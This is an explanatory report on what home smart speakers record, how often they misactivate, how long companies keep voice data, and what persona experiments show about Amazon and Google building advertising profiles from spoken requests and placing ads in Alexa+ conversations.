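# Household voice data and persuasive AI: what home devices collect, infer and sell with

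## What does household listening have to do with persuasive AI?

Smart speakers, televisions and wearable recorders put microphones in rooms where people talk to one another. Ambient listening means keeping such a microphone on in a living space, whether the device waits for a trigger word or transcribes everything. Many of these devices have a voice assistant, such as Alexa, Google Assistant, Gemini or Siri, which is software that acts on spoken requests, usually on the company's remote computers (the cloud). Persuasive AI is any AI system that a company, a campaign or anyone else uses to change what people buy, believe or do.

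For years, household listening and advertising were only loosely connected. An assistant took a request, the company learned something about the customer, and an advertisement might appear later on a web page. Now a single product can do all of this. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes advertisements that put brand messages into the dialogue between a customer and Alexa+, the newest version of Amazon's assistant. Speech that a device picks up could therefore shape what the assistant later recommends, though how far this happens depends a good deal on the kind of speech.

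### How many homes have the devices

In Pew Research Center's survey *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 35% of 5,119 US adults reported having a smart speaker. The market researcher Parks Associates puts the figure at half of US internet households, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). The two figures do not conflict, because Parks counts households rather than people, leaves out homes without internet, and includes smart displays, which are speakers with a screen.

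Ownership is higher in Britain, where about 49% of adults say they own a voice-activated speaker, according to *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the communications regulator Ofcom. That is up from 38% four years earlier but almost unchanged in the past year. About 72% of UK households have an internet-connected television, and 52% of adults had used a voice assistant on some device in the previous three months.

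Smart speaker use is lower in the European Union. In 2024, the latest year with figures, 16% of people there used a virtual assistant on a smart speaker, according to official statistics reported by Euronews (2025). Internet-connected televisions are far more common, with 58% of people using one, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025).

Amazon (2026) says that "hundreds of millions of customers" use the new Alexa, called Alexa+, and talk to it two to three times more than before. This company figure counts customers rather than homes, and it may overstate use on home devices because people can also reach Alexa+ through a phone app or a website. Ownership figures understate how many people are recorded, because a kitchen speaker picks up more people than its buyer. The person who set up a device and accepted its terms is the registrant. Everyone else whose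 speech it records, from a spouse to a visiting plumber, is a non-registrant.

### Requests, accidents and transcripts

Arguments about "listening devices" often run together three kinds of data.

A deliberate request begins with a wake word, the word or phrase that makes a device start sending audio to the cloud. Some devices use a button instead. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explain that a recording of the request then goes to Amazon's cloud, where software turns it into text and works out a reply.

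In a misactivation, a device accidentally starts recording when nobody has said the wake word to it. Amazon calls this a "false wake" and gives the examples of someone saying the name "Alex" and a voice on television saying "Alexa". Amazon checks the audio again in the cloud and ends the stream if it doesn't detect the wake word, but some speech has already left the house by then. Something similar can happen in Follow Up Mode, which lets a person continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. The mode turns on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+.

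In continuous transcription, a device or app turns any speech in range into text without waiting for a trigger. Some wearable recorders work this way, including Amazon's Bee devices.

Evidence about one kind of data is weak evidence about the others. Research showing that companies use spoken requests for advertising does not show that smart speakers transcribe every conversation, though someone who complains of a bad back over dinner and then sees an advertisement for office chairs may conclude that theirs does. Similarly, Amazon answers "No" when asked whether Alexa records all conversations, which rules out continuous transcription but does not explain what the company does with the requests it receives.

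### A remark about sleep

Suppose a woman says to her husband at breakfast, "I was awake half the night again." Her husband set up the smart speaker on the counter, so she is a non-registrant. Her remark would have to pass through six steps to become a sales pitch aimed at her. Below, "routine" means a company describes the step as normal practice or researchers have observed it. "Possible" means the technology allows it. "Unproven" means there is no public evidence of it.

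1. A microphone captures speech. The speaker's microphone is already on, since the device has to compare the sounds in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word. That much is routine. Recording is another matter: by default, Amazon says, the device stores no audio and sends none until it detects the word. The woman did not say it. On an ordinary speaker, then, only a misactivation or an open follow-up window would capture her remark, which makes capture possible. If she wore a recorder that transcribed all day, it would be routine.

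2. Audio or text leaves the home. Had she asked, "Alexa, why do I keep waking at three?", a recording would have gone to the cloud as a matter of routine. Her remark to her husband could travel the same way if the device recorded it by accident, so here too the word is "possible". Detection does not always involve sending, however. A customer can set some Echo speakers to start an automated action when they detect snoring or coughing, and Amazon says that this feature neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud. A device can register a bad night without any sound leaving the bedroom.

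3. Software infers interests and traits. This is profiling: inferring a person's traits, interests or circumstances from data about them. Often the product is an interest label, a category such as "fashion" or "high income" that a company attaches to an account for advertising. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, studied the practice with persona experiments, in which they created new accounts, fed each one a consistent theme and looked at how the company labelled it. Google and Amazon attached labels; Apple's Siri produced none. Profiling from requests is therefore routine at two of the three companies, though some of the labels were wrong. A label from one question about waking at three is only possible, because the researchers trained each account with a whole set of queries and then waited days for labels to appear. A label from the overheard remark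 is unproven. It might also land on the wrong person, since the account is the husband's and he may sleep perfectly well.

4. Software may estimate emotion. Affect detection means estimating a person's emotional state from voice, words, face or behaviour, and here it might pick up weariness in the woman's tone. Amazon has at least considered the commercial use. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Your Echos are Heard*, cite an Amazon patent on advertising based on physical and emotional characteristics of the voice, with cough drops for a customer who has a cold as the example. A patent shows that a company thought an idea worth protecting. It does not show that any product works that way. Amazon does say that Alexa+ adapts its tone, so that it can sound empathetic when a customer's favourite team loses, but the match result is enough for that and nobody's voice need come into it. Estimating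 emotion from speech is possible; using the estimate to sell things at home is unproven.

5. The result selects a message or a moment. Choosing a message from a request is routine. By Amazon's own account, a customer who asks Alexa for recipe ideas might then see or hear advertisements for cooking utensils. A question about insomnia could bring up mattresses in the same way, which is possible. Choosing the moment would mean holding the offer back until late evening, when she dreads going to bed, and that is unproven. So is going further and fitting the argument to her. Personalised persuasion means adapting a persuasive message to what the sender knows about the person receiving it. Showing a mattress advertisement to a bad sleeper is plain targeting. Telling her that this mattress would stop her snapping at the children is personalised persuasion.

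6. An AI system delivers the message in conversation. For shopping requests this is now routine. In an example from Amazon Ads, a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras", a sponsored product appears among the results, and the customer can ask Alexa+ about it or have it put in the cart. A sponsored pillow in reply to a question about sleep is possible. Amazon even sells a device for the setting: Echo Time, a bedside clock with Alexa+ and no camera, which Amazon announced in October 2026. But for the breakfast remark to return that night as a spoken suggestion, every earlier step would have to succeed with speech that nobody addressed to the device. That is unproven.

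How far the sentence about sleep is likely to get along this path thus depends heavily on whom the woman is talking to. If she asks the assistant about her sleep, most of the path is open, and companies describe much of it themselves. If she says the same thing to her husband, the first step requires an accident, and everything from the third step on is guesswork.

### What conversation changes

Companies learned mostly a list of commands from older voice assistants, which set timers and played songs, but they can learn more from conversation. Amazon Ads gives advertisers the example of a customer who tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their kid's room, which reveals an intention, a preference and the existence of a child. EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told investors in 2025 that longer conversations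 would make room for advertising, both to help people discover products and "as a lever to drive revenue".

The larger change is in how assistants can respond to customers. If a customer thinks a mattress costs too much, an assistant can offer a cheaper one, explain the returns policy and place the order, none of which a banner advertisement can do. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) announces a format that lets customers go from seeing an advertisement to paying without leaving the conversation. In its pizza example, Alexa draws on the customer's past conversations with it for their favourite toppings and asks whether they would like a large pepperoni for a relaxing night in. The customer was already hungry and had opened the advertisement, so the example involves little persuasion, but the technology would be much the same if the seller were pushing harder.

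People also bring these systems questions they might once have taken to a doctor or a friend. In the Pew Research Center survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots. One in five used them for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support. The survey questions covered chatbots in general, not home speakers, but a speaker that runs a conversational model lends itself to the same use. Someone who asks why they can't sleep wants advice, and if a sponsor has paid for part of the reply, they have reason to want to know which part. A web page can mark an advertisement with a box or a label, but a spoken answer has to identify it in words.

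None of this establishes that conversational selling works better than ordinary selling. Advanced Television repeats an Amazon figure that US customers who use Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, spend on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. But people planning a big purchase have more reason to consult a shopping assistant, so what the assistant said may explain little of the gap. Amazon Ads gives a narrower, more informative figure, reporting that adding AI-written conversation prompts to one type of ad raised conversions (views that end in a purchase or another action the advertiser wants) by 6%. That effect is modest, and it comes from shopping pages, where people have already gone to buy.

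### Ordinary personalisation, or an intrusion

In Voicebot's *Amazon Uses Alexa to Target Ads* (2022), Amazon spokesman Eric Sveum said that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform the ads they see. He called this "not an atypical practice", said customers can opt out at any time, and denied that Amazon shares Alexa requests with advertising networks. His defence has some merit, since a shop that suggests lids to someone who has just bought a saucepan is not spying on them. Most people who avoid connected devices also do not seem to do so because of privacy. Among Europeans who had never used one, Eurostat found that 41% saw no need, while 8% cited privacy concerns.

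Critics answer that the home is the most private setting people have, and that a company that makes money from what they say there has reason to collect as much as it can. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist who led research on Alexa advertising, told WashU, the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, that "surveillance is the business model of the internet". Part of his complaint was that Amazon's privacy disclosures did not mention using speaker interactions to target advertisements until the company amended them after his team released its findings. Straight Arrow's *Amazon’s CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations* reports that privacy advocates have since objected to advertising in those conversations because Amazon now uploads all Alexa recordings with no way to opt out. These recordings contain what Alexa hears after it wakes, not everything said in the room.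 Customers can tell Amazon not to save them, but the audio still goes to the cloud.

The meaning of "control" therefore matters. A customer who turns off Amazon's interest-based advertisements on Alexa will still get advertisements and may still get personalised recommendations. The setting does not apply to Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when the customer uses them through Alexa. Only the account holder can change it, so the woman at breakfast would have to ask her husband to do it.

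## When do home devices record, and what leaves the house?

Advertising settings only matter for speech that has left the house. Whether speech leaves depends on a small program inside the speaker that listens for a wake word and sometimes mistakes another word for it.

### From sound in the room to audio in the cloud

The most detailed public account of that program dates from 2020. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full access to the October 2019 software on a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. Details will have changed since, but Amazon's current description of the process broadly matches theirs.

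When an Echo detects its wake word, it uploads the word and a little of the sound just before it. Schönherr and colleagues measured about half a second, and Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives the figure as "a fraction of a second". To do this, the device has to keep the latest sound in a rolling buffer, a short stretch of memory that new sound keeps overwriting. If someone breaks off an argument to say "Alexa, stop", the last word or so of the argument also goes to Amazon.

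A small speech-recognition model on the device compares incoming sound with the wake word. The model for "Computer", one of the wake words an Echo owner can choose, took up less than 2 megabytes, and wake-word detection used about half of the processor's time. The software gave each candidate sound a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Echo woke up if the score was above 0.57. If the score was between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo registered a near miss but didn't turn on its light or upload anything.

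Setting that threshold high makes people repeat themselves, but setting it low makes the speaker respond to words that only resemble its wake word. Amazon's engineers lowered the threshold to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then. That change should also cause more false triggers. Google has let owners adjust the sensitivity of its speakers since April 2020.

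Once the score passes the threshold, the light comes on and the device starts sending audio to the cloud, where a larger model checks for the wake word again. Schönherr and colleagues found that when the larger model did not detect the wake word, the server stopped the Echo, but one to two seconds of household sound had already been sent. If the cloud model also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the device can send ten seconds or more. All the major makers they tested, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, used a cloud check.

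On the Echo that researchers examined, the server signalled the device to stop sending sound when the spoken answer to a genuine request began. Amazon now says only that the stream closes when Alexa has determined that the interaction is over.

The light was a fairly reliable guide to when a speaker was sending audio. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo sent microphone sound only while it was lit, and their analysis of network traffic suggested the same of every other speaker they tested except Xiaomi's. That speaker seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word, without lighting up, so that the cloud could check for wake words the device had missed.

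Before uploading audio, the Echo also compared it with a list of 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, so that an actor saying "Alexa" on television would not wake speakers across the country. It periodically reported matches to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues warned that a company could abuse such reports to build a record of what a household watches, though they did not show that Amazon had done so.

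### Speaking without the wake word

Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets people continue a conversation with Alexa without repeating the wake word. In the original version, the speaker kept listening for five seconds after each reply, according to TechRadar's *What is Amazon Follow-Up Mode?*. Without a wake word, the software has to determine from the speech itself whether a remark is meant for it. Amazon says that customers who leave Alexa+ keep the mode unless they have turned it off. On some Echo Show displays, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen.

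Google has made a similar change. With Gemini for Home, its new conversational assistant for speakers and displays, the microphone stays active after the answer to some requests. It also stays active throughout Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations. Google says the microphone turns off after "a brief period of inactivity" and an indicator stays visible until then. Google asks customers to make sure other people in the home know about this.

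In the breakfast example, if the husband asks for the weather just before his wife mentions her bad night, the microphone is still open when she speaks.

### How often speakers misfire

Two research teams measured misactivations carefully, both on devices from around 2019. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put seven speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, more than a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The team used a camera to detect when the activation lights came on, and compared those activations with network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, with the log of recordings that customers can see. They used subtitles to check whether anyone had said the wake word.

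The figure people tend to quote from this study, 0.95 misactivations an hour, comes from the worst pairing of device and programme, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" and the teen drama *Riverdale*. Across all 12 shows, the same device had 53 distinct misactivations, or about 0.4 for each hour of material, compared with 54 for a Harman Kardon speaker with Microsoft's Cortana and 51 for Apple's HomePod. Echo Dots set to "Alexa" misactivated much less often, and the third-generation model never exceeded 0.18 an hour on any show. Dubois and colleagues say on the study's web page that they replaced their preliminary findings with these figures in July 2020, after improving their method, so earlier press reports may carry superseded numbers.

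The median misactivation lasted four seconds or less on every device, but on the HomePod one in ten lasted at least ten seconds. Most misactivations were inconsistent, appearing in fewer than a quarter of the repeat runs of the same dialogue. Some triggers sounded like the wake word and others barely did. "Pickle" woke a speaker listening for "Echo". Everyday phrases also woke speakers, such as "I care about" for "Alexa" and "I was in" for "Amazon".

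The researchers found no sign of secret wake words or deliberate recording. Unclear speech, such as a heavy accent, a low voice or the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos*, seemed to trigger more accidental activations. Some households may therefore send more accidental audio than others simply because of how they talk. The activation log for Amazon and Google devices matched the camera footage in more than 96% of cases. In four cases the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the device had sent audio.

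Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a loudspeaker about a metre away and a light sensor taped to each device. They played 24-hour samples of television shows, news broadcasts and recordings of people reading aloud, and replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. In 288 hours of English material, "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers, Google's speaker 16 and the HomePod 8. Cortana had 197, but Microsoft's cloud check rejected all but eight of them. Across all the speakers, cloud checks let through about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word. Six hours of everyday noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers.

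The two teams ran careful experiments but got surprisingly different results. On television shows alone, a third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" misfired about 0.26 times an hour in the German laboratory, while the same model's highest rate for any show in the American laboratory was 0.18. The German rate was higher even though that team excluded triggers from related words such as "Alexander", which the American team's rules would have counted. Different programmes and loudness may explain the gap, but either way, a rate measured in one room is only a rough guide to the rate in another.

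Newer studies show that false activations persist, but not how common they are. *Privacy Implications of Smart Speaker Inadvertent Activations* describes an experiment in which researchers played 120 hours of video to Apple, Google and Amazon speakers. They found frequent false activations linked to particular words, and the devices sent out data when these occurred. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tests a method for recognising false activations on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Human labellers judged 1,309 of them, or 36%, to be unintentional. This doesn't mean that a third of what people's speakers record is accidental, because a test collection for studying mistakes may contain more of them than ordinary use does. Nobody seems to have published an hourly rate of false activations for speakers running Alexa+ or Gemini for Home.

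### What a year might add up to

The older rates allow a rough estimate for a household, assuming that one smart speaker misfires at the same rate all year and is within range of four hours of speech a day, counting conversation and television. That is 1,460 hours of speech a year.

| Speaker and wake word | What it heard | Misactivations per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot, "Alexa" (Schönherr and colleagues) | Real dinner parties | 0.04 | about 60 |
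| Google Home Mini (Schönherr and colleagues) | Television, news, reading aloud | 0.06 | about 80 |
| Google Home Mini (Schönherr and colleagues) | Real dinner parties | 0.29 | about 430 |
| Echo Dot, "Alexa" (Schönherr and colleagues) | Television, news, reading aloud | 0.34 | about 500 |
| Echo Dot, "Echo" (Dubois and colleagues) | All 12 television shows | 0.40 | about 580 |
| Echo Dot, "Echo" (Dubois and colleagues) | *Riverdale* only | 0.95 | about 1,390 |

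The dinner-party recordings are the closest data here to family conversation. They were made in 20 homes, with four people at each table. But only 24 hours of them were played to the smart speakers, and the "Alexa" row is based on a single trigger. The Google speaker did worse on dinner talk than on television, so real conversation may not always cause fewer false triggers.

These estimates are probably high. Both teams played their material twice and counted a trigger once if it happened either time, so playing it once could produce as few as half as many triggers. Dubois and colleagues also saw many of the Echo Dots' repeatable misactivations fade within three months, which suggests that Amazon was adjusting its detection. However, follow-up modes have since added another way for devices to record by accident, which neither experiment measured.

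One smart speaker of that generation therefore plausibly makes between a few dozen and several hundred accidental recordings a year. Many would last only a second or two before the cloud cut them off. Five hundred recordings of four seconds each come to about half an hour of sound out of 1,460 hours of speech. This is only a small fraction of what the household says, but the household cannot choose which part is recorded, and people have gone to court over recordings of this kind.

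### The people who listened

In the summer of 2019, news organisations reported that company employees were listening to voice assistant recordings to transcribe and label them. Dubois and colleagues note that several companies had given this work to outside contractors, and that some recordings contained private and intimate moments. Customers had mostly assumed that a machine handled their recordings. Schönherr and colleagues report that many companies paused their programmes after the uproar.

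Amazon says that people still review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to help train its software. In its example, a reviewer notices that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Reviewers may also judge whether an answer was accurate, appropriate and properly personalised. Customers can review and delete their recordings, and can use a privacy setting to control whether Amazon uses them to improve its services. Human review has an engineering purpose, because software cannot easily detect its own mishearings and someone has to label accidental recordings as errors. But Amazon does not say how small the sample is, and with hundreds of millions of customers even a tiny fraction could be a lot of conversations.

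Google is stricter about audio. Its reviewers may read and annotate interactions with Gemini for Home, but they do not get audio recordings unless the customer has separately agreed to share them. Google also uses transcripts of accidental activations to reduce such errors for everyone. It advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This is sensible for typed questions, but it is not much help when a device mistakes a confidential remark for "Hey Google".

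### The end of local processing on Echo

Until Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could keep their recordings at home by using a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process spoken requests itself. DCD, a trade publication about data centres, reports that Amazon offered it only to customers in the United States and on only three models: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15.

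Amazon told affected customers by email that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". That reason is credible for Alexa+, which runs on large language models far too big for a kitchen speaker and, according to DCD, sends each request to whichever of several models suits it best. It is less convincing as a reason to remove the local processing option for customers who only wanted to turn off the lights, since local processing had handled simple commands like that. Amazon also told DCD that it was concentrating on the privacy tools "that our customers use most", which implies that few people had chosen this one, but it gave no figure. Whether on-device processing could work as a remedy more widely depends partly on the technology and partly on what companies want to pay for.

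The change required affected customers to send their voice recordings to Amazon's cloud, but not to let Amazon keep them. According to The Washington Times (2025), Amazon moved these customers to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which deletes the audio once Amazon has processed the request. Some coverage overstated the change. For example, the German technology news site heise announced in the headline of *Amazon Alexa* that Amazon would store all voice recordings in the cloud.

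Any Alexa customer can still choose that setting, but Amazon then deletes the voice ID of everyone on the account. A voice ID is the acoustic model that lets Alexa tell household members apart and fetch the right person's calendar, reminders or music. The setting also protects less than its name suggests, because Amazon deletes the audio but keeps the text of each request for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. It keeps the text partly so that customers can review their requests and partly to improve its services.

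### What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home keep

Amazon customers can have recordings and transcripts deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. Amazon presents both periods as choices, so if a customer picks neither, the recordings apparently stay until the customer deletes them manually. Google, by contrast, saves requests for 18 months by default in a log called Home History, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Customers can change this to 3 or 36 months, stop the automatic deletion or turn the log off. Google keeps the audio itself only if customers have opted in to sharing recordings.

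By default, Amazon keeps a recording of what someone says, while Google keeps a transcript. A transcript of "why do I keep waking at three?" shows that somebody sleeps badly. A recording also preserves how tired they sounded and perhaps who was talking in the background, and the company could analyse it again years later with better software.

When Google's log is off, Google still saves activity for up to 24 hours to run the service and keep it secure. While the log is on, Google uses requests to train its generative AI models. If it doesn't recognise a guest's voice, it stores the guest's transcripts temporarily to fix technical problems but does not train its AI models on them.

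Deletion has limits at Amazon too. After a customer deletes a conversation, the company may keep other records from it, including the products they searched for, the actions Alexa took and information they provided. Some of this is unavoidable, since deleting a request for a reminder would otherwise delete the reminder. But if a woman asks Alexa about pillows and then deletes the recording, Amazon may still have a record that she was looking for them. It may also keep using models it trained on the deleted data.

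### A camera in the speaker

On 28 October 2026, Amazon introduced the Echo Studio with Home Camera, a smart speaker that costs $249.99, $30 more than the ordinary Echo Studio. *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the 13-megapixel camera is the only difference between the two. Owners can use the Alexa app to view the room while they are out, and they can show things to Alexa+. *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026) gives Amazon's examples of holding up a board game to hear the rules or a box of cereal to reorder it.

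Kerns finds these uses contrived and notes that the best place for a loudspeaker may be a poor place for a camera. Still, the cereal box is a small example of what a shopping assistant with a camera could do, and a picture of a kitchen shelf contains a lot that nobody would think to say aloud. According to Popa, a button turns off the microphones and the camera, and an indicator shows when images or video are going to the cloud. Amazon still sells the version without a camera.

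On some Echo devices with cameras, customers can create a visual ID, a numerical description of their face. When the device recognises them, Alexa may send a signal to the cloud to fetch their reminders or news before they have said anything. Echo Time, a bedside clock, can use ultrasound to sense its owner's breathing and choose when to wake them. This feature is off by default.

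## Do home devices turn what people say and watch into advertising profiles?

Outsiders cannot inspect the software that handles a spoken request in Amazon's or Google's cloud, or the database where a resulting label might be stored. Most of what the public knows about profiling in the home comes from researchers who fed these services made-up information and observed what came back.

### How outsiders test a closed service

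Researchers usually start with a persona experiment, in which one new account talks only about fashion and an otherwise identical account stays silent. Any difference in how the company treats them probably comes from the talk. Keeping the accounts otherwise identical is hard, and can require a separate phone number for each, a factory reset between users and the same apparent location. A well-controlled experiment can show that requests cause labels or advertisements, but not how the company treats a real household, where several people ask about many different things. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies the method with AI agents and changes one attribute of a persona at a time, for example changing the persona's home from Arizona to Texas while keeping education and politics the same.

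Researchers can then request each account's data to see how the company has treated it. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and California's CCPA give people a right to the data a company holds about them. Amazon's reply includes a file of the interests it has assigned to the account, and Google displays its labels on its My Ad Center page. A label in the company's records is the most direct evidence of profiling that an outsider can get. A missing label is much weaker evidence that no profiling took place, because the company may hold inferences it doesn't disclose.

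Advertising auctions provide less direct evidence. When someone opens a web page, advertisers often bid for the space on it, and on sites that use a system called header bidding, the bids can be visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so consistently higher bids for the fashion account suggest that advertisers have information about it. The bids don't show what that information is or how advertisers got it. They also vary with the day of the week and the site's popularity.

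Researchers can also put their own router between a device and the internet. They can then see which servers the device contacts, how often, and how much data it exchanges. Encryption usually hides the content, and they can't see from the router what one company's servers later send to another's.

### Ten Echos, nine interests

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023), the published version of their Alexa study, combined all of these methods. The researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Nine speakers were each given a theme (connected cars, dating, fashion, health, navigation, pets, religion, smart homes or wine), and the tenth was a control.

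For each theme, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed skills, which are apps that other companies make for Alexa, and played the skills' sample phrases to the speaker in a synthetic voice. They installed no skills on the control Echo and played it no phrases. They visited popular websites while logged in to each persona's Amazon account, six times after installing the skills and another 25 times after playing the phrases.

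When asked for the personas' data, Amazon returned interest labels for only three of the nine. It labeled the fashion persona as interested in fashion, beauty and video entertainment, and the health persona as interested in DIY tools. The smart home persona's labels were electronics, DIY, and home and kitchen, though pet supplies had replaced electronics a few weeks later. Some of these labels are good guesses and others look like noise, but they show that Amazon was inferring advertising interests from what people did with an Echo. Amazon's later replies for five accounts, including the control, did not contain the file listing interests.

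Installing the skills made no visible difference to bids. After the personas used them, the median bid for every theme was about two to five times the control's, and average bids were about 1.3 to 2.6 times the control's. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine themes: cars, dating, fashion, navigation, pets and religion.

The study's best-known figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more, compares the highest bids for the health persona with the control's average bid, so it doesn't show a typical difference. Health was also one of the three themes for which the overall difference was not significant. The fashion persona's peak of 27 times the control's average has better support, but it also reflects the highest bids rather than typical ones.

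Of the six personas that drew significantly higher bids, only fashion had any interest labels in Amazon's files. Amazon's disclosure may have been incomplete, or advertisers may have been responding to something other than the labels. Each persona was also a single account, so a quirk of one account could look like an effect of its theme. That is less likely because bids did not differ before the personas spoke.

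The advertisements themselves were weaker evidence. The researchers collected 20,210 of them and examined by hand the 334 from Amazon and the makers of the installed skills, which seemed most likely to be personalised. They counted an advertisement as personalised if only one persona saw it and it matched that persona's skills. The health persona, whose skills included one on air quality and one on essential oils, saw advertisements for a dehumidifier seven times and for essential oils once. The smart home persona, which had a Dyson skill, saw one advertisement for a Dyson vacuum cleaner and one for its accessories. Only the religion persona saw certain advertisements for a Wi-Fi router and a Kindle, for no obvious reason.

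### Cookies, skills and missing policies

While the personas browsed, 41 other companies synced their cookies with Amazon. In cookie syncing, two companies match the identifying codes that each has given to the same browser, so they can recognise the same person and combine their data. The 41 companies sent their codes to Amazon, but Amazon did not send its own back. Those companies also synced with 247 others.

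Iqbal and colleagues found that these partners generally bid more than other advertisers, and took this as a possible sign that Amazon was sharing data from Echos. However, the partners also bid about three times as much as other advertisers, on average, for the control account, which had no Echo conversations to share. The team also found the same kind of syncing in data from earlier research. The 41 companies could therefore link their records to Amazon's, but the study does not show that they received anything people said to Alexa.

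The researchers concluded that Amazon played a crucial role in the targeting, and perhaps the only one. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted third parties. About 8% of the traffic was for advertising or tracking, most of it Amazon's own. Six skills contacted outside advertising or tracking services but played no advertisements, which Amazon's rules restricted for skills of their type. No skill maker appeared to target the personas with advertisements across the web.

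Alexa skills have an official way to target ads. Amazon's *About Alexa Advertising ID* explains that when a skill carries advertising, Alexa sends it a unique ID for the customer and the customer's preference about interest-based ads. The skill's maker can use the ID to target ads and measure their results.

Customers would have struggled to find out what the skills did with their data. Only 214 of the 450 skills linked to a privacy policy, and 26 of those links didn't work. Of the remaining 188 policies, 129 never mentioned Alexa or Amazon, and just ten stated clearly that Amazon collects data. Thirty-two skills contacted companies other than Amazon. Ten of these had a policy, and six disclosed at least one such contact, whether clearly or vaguely.

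### What Amazon disputed and what it confirmed

Amazon objected that many of the study's conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation by the authors", according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. This is a fair criticism of the argument about data sharing, which infers hidden transfers from auction prices, but a poor answer to the interest labels, because Amazon itself supplied them.

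MediaPost's *Amazon Battles Alexa Users Over Ad-Targeting Claims* reports that, after two Alexa users sued Amazon, the company told the court they had no good-faith basis for alleging that it uses recordings to target advertisements. Amazon acknowledged that it sometimes uses "transaction data" from Alexa and wrote that it "widely and clearly discloses that fact."

A record that someone ordered dog food contains far less information than a recording of them ordering it, but both indicate that they have a dog. Iqbal and colleagues also distinguished voice recordings from records of interactions. They wrote that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings for targeted advertisements, and they studied the records of interactions instead.

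The claim of clear disclosure is harder to accept, because Amazon's Alexa privacy pages did not mention the advertising use until after the study came out. Iqbal and colleagues cite copies from September and October 2022 that still omit it, months after they released the first version of their study. Amazon's general explanation, *Interest-Based Ads*, mentions "your interactions with Amazon sites, content, or services", which covers smart speakers without naming them.

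### What ordinary requests reveal

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested what the assistants learn without any skills, a question the Alexa study left open. They ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months, counting each label check, batch of questions or settings change on an account as one experiment. In the main round, in summer 2024, they usually used ten new accounts for each persona, played recorded questions to the assistant and checked for labels for up to four weeks.

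Siri produced no labels. The researchers also linked new Google accounts to the device, in case Google was learning from searches it handled for Siri, and found no labels there either. Apple's privacy policy allows it to infer interests for advertising, so the result reflects what Apple disclosed at the time of the test and doesn't rule out later profiling.

Asking Alexa general questions produced no labels for any of the seven interests the team tested, including fashion, electronics and pet supplies. But commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the expected label on every account, after about eight days on average. The same actions on Amazon's website produced the same labels about as quickly, so Amazon seems to treat spoken and typed shopping lists in much the same way.

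This suggests that the woman who wakes at three would get no visible interest label from asking Alexa why she sleeps badly, but might well get one from telling it to add a pillow to the shopping list. The fashion persona in the skills study got labels from using fashion skills, so shopping commands are not the only way to get one.

Google began guessing users' traits before anyone had spoken. The team created 200 accounts and left them alone for a week. Google labelled 195 of them as homeowners, 195 as people without children, and 194 as having a "moderately high" income. Personas that then asked the questions of a parent with a toddler or a teenager were still labelled childless throughout the experiment, and no questions about money changed the income label.

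Seven labels did respond to voice or web activity. For each, the table shows the share of accounts that received the intended label. The web figures come from only five accounts per label.

| Google label | Spoken questions | Same questions on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |
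| Attending college | 0% | 60% |
| High school diploma | 0% | 20% |

On average across these seven labels, web searches produced the label 63% of the time and speech 34%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give the speech average as 48%, but that figure leaves out the two labels that speech never produced. Web searches took about two days on average to change a label, compared with 18 for speech. At least in 2024, typing a question into Google was more revealing than asking it aloud. The researchers found that Google Assistant requests produced demographic labels, but saw no sign that they produced interests such as cars or fashion.

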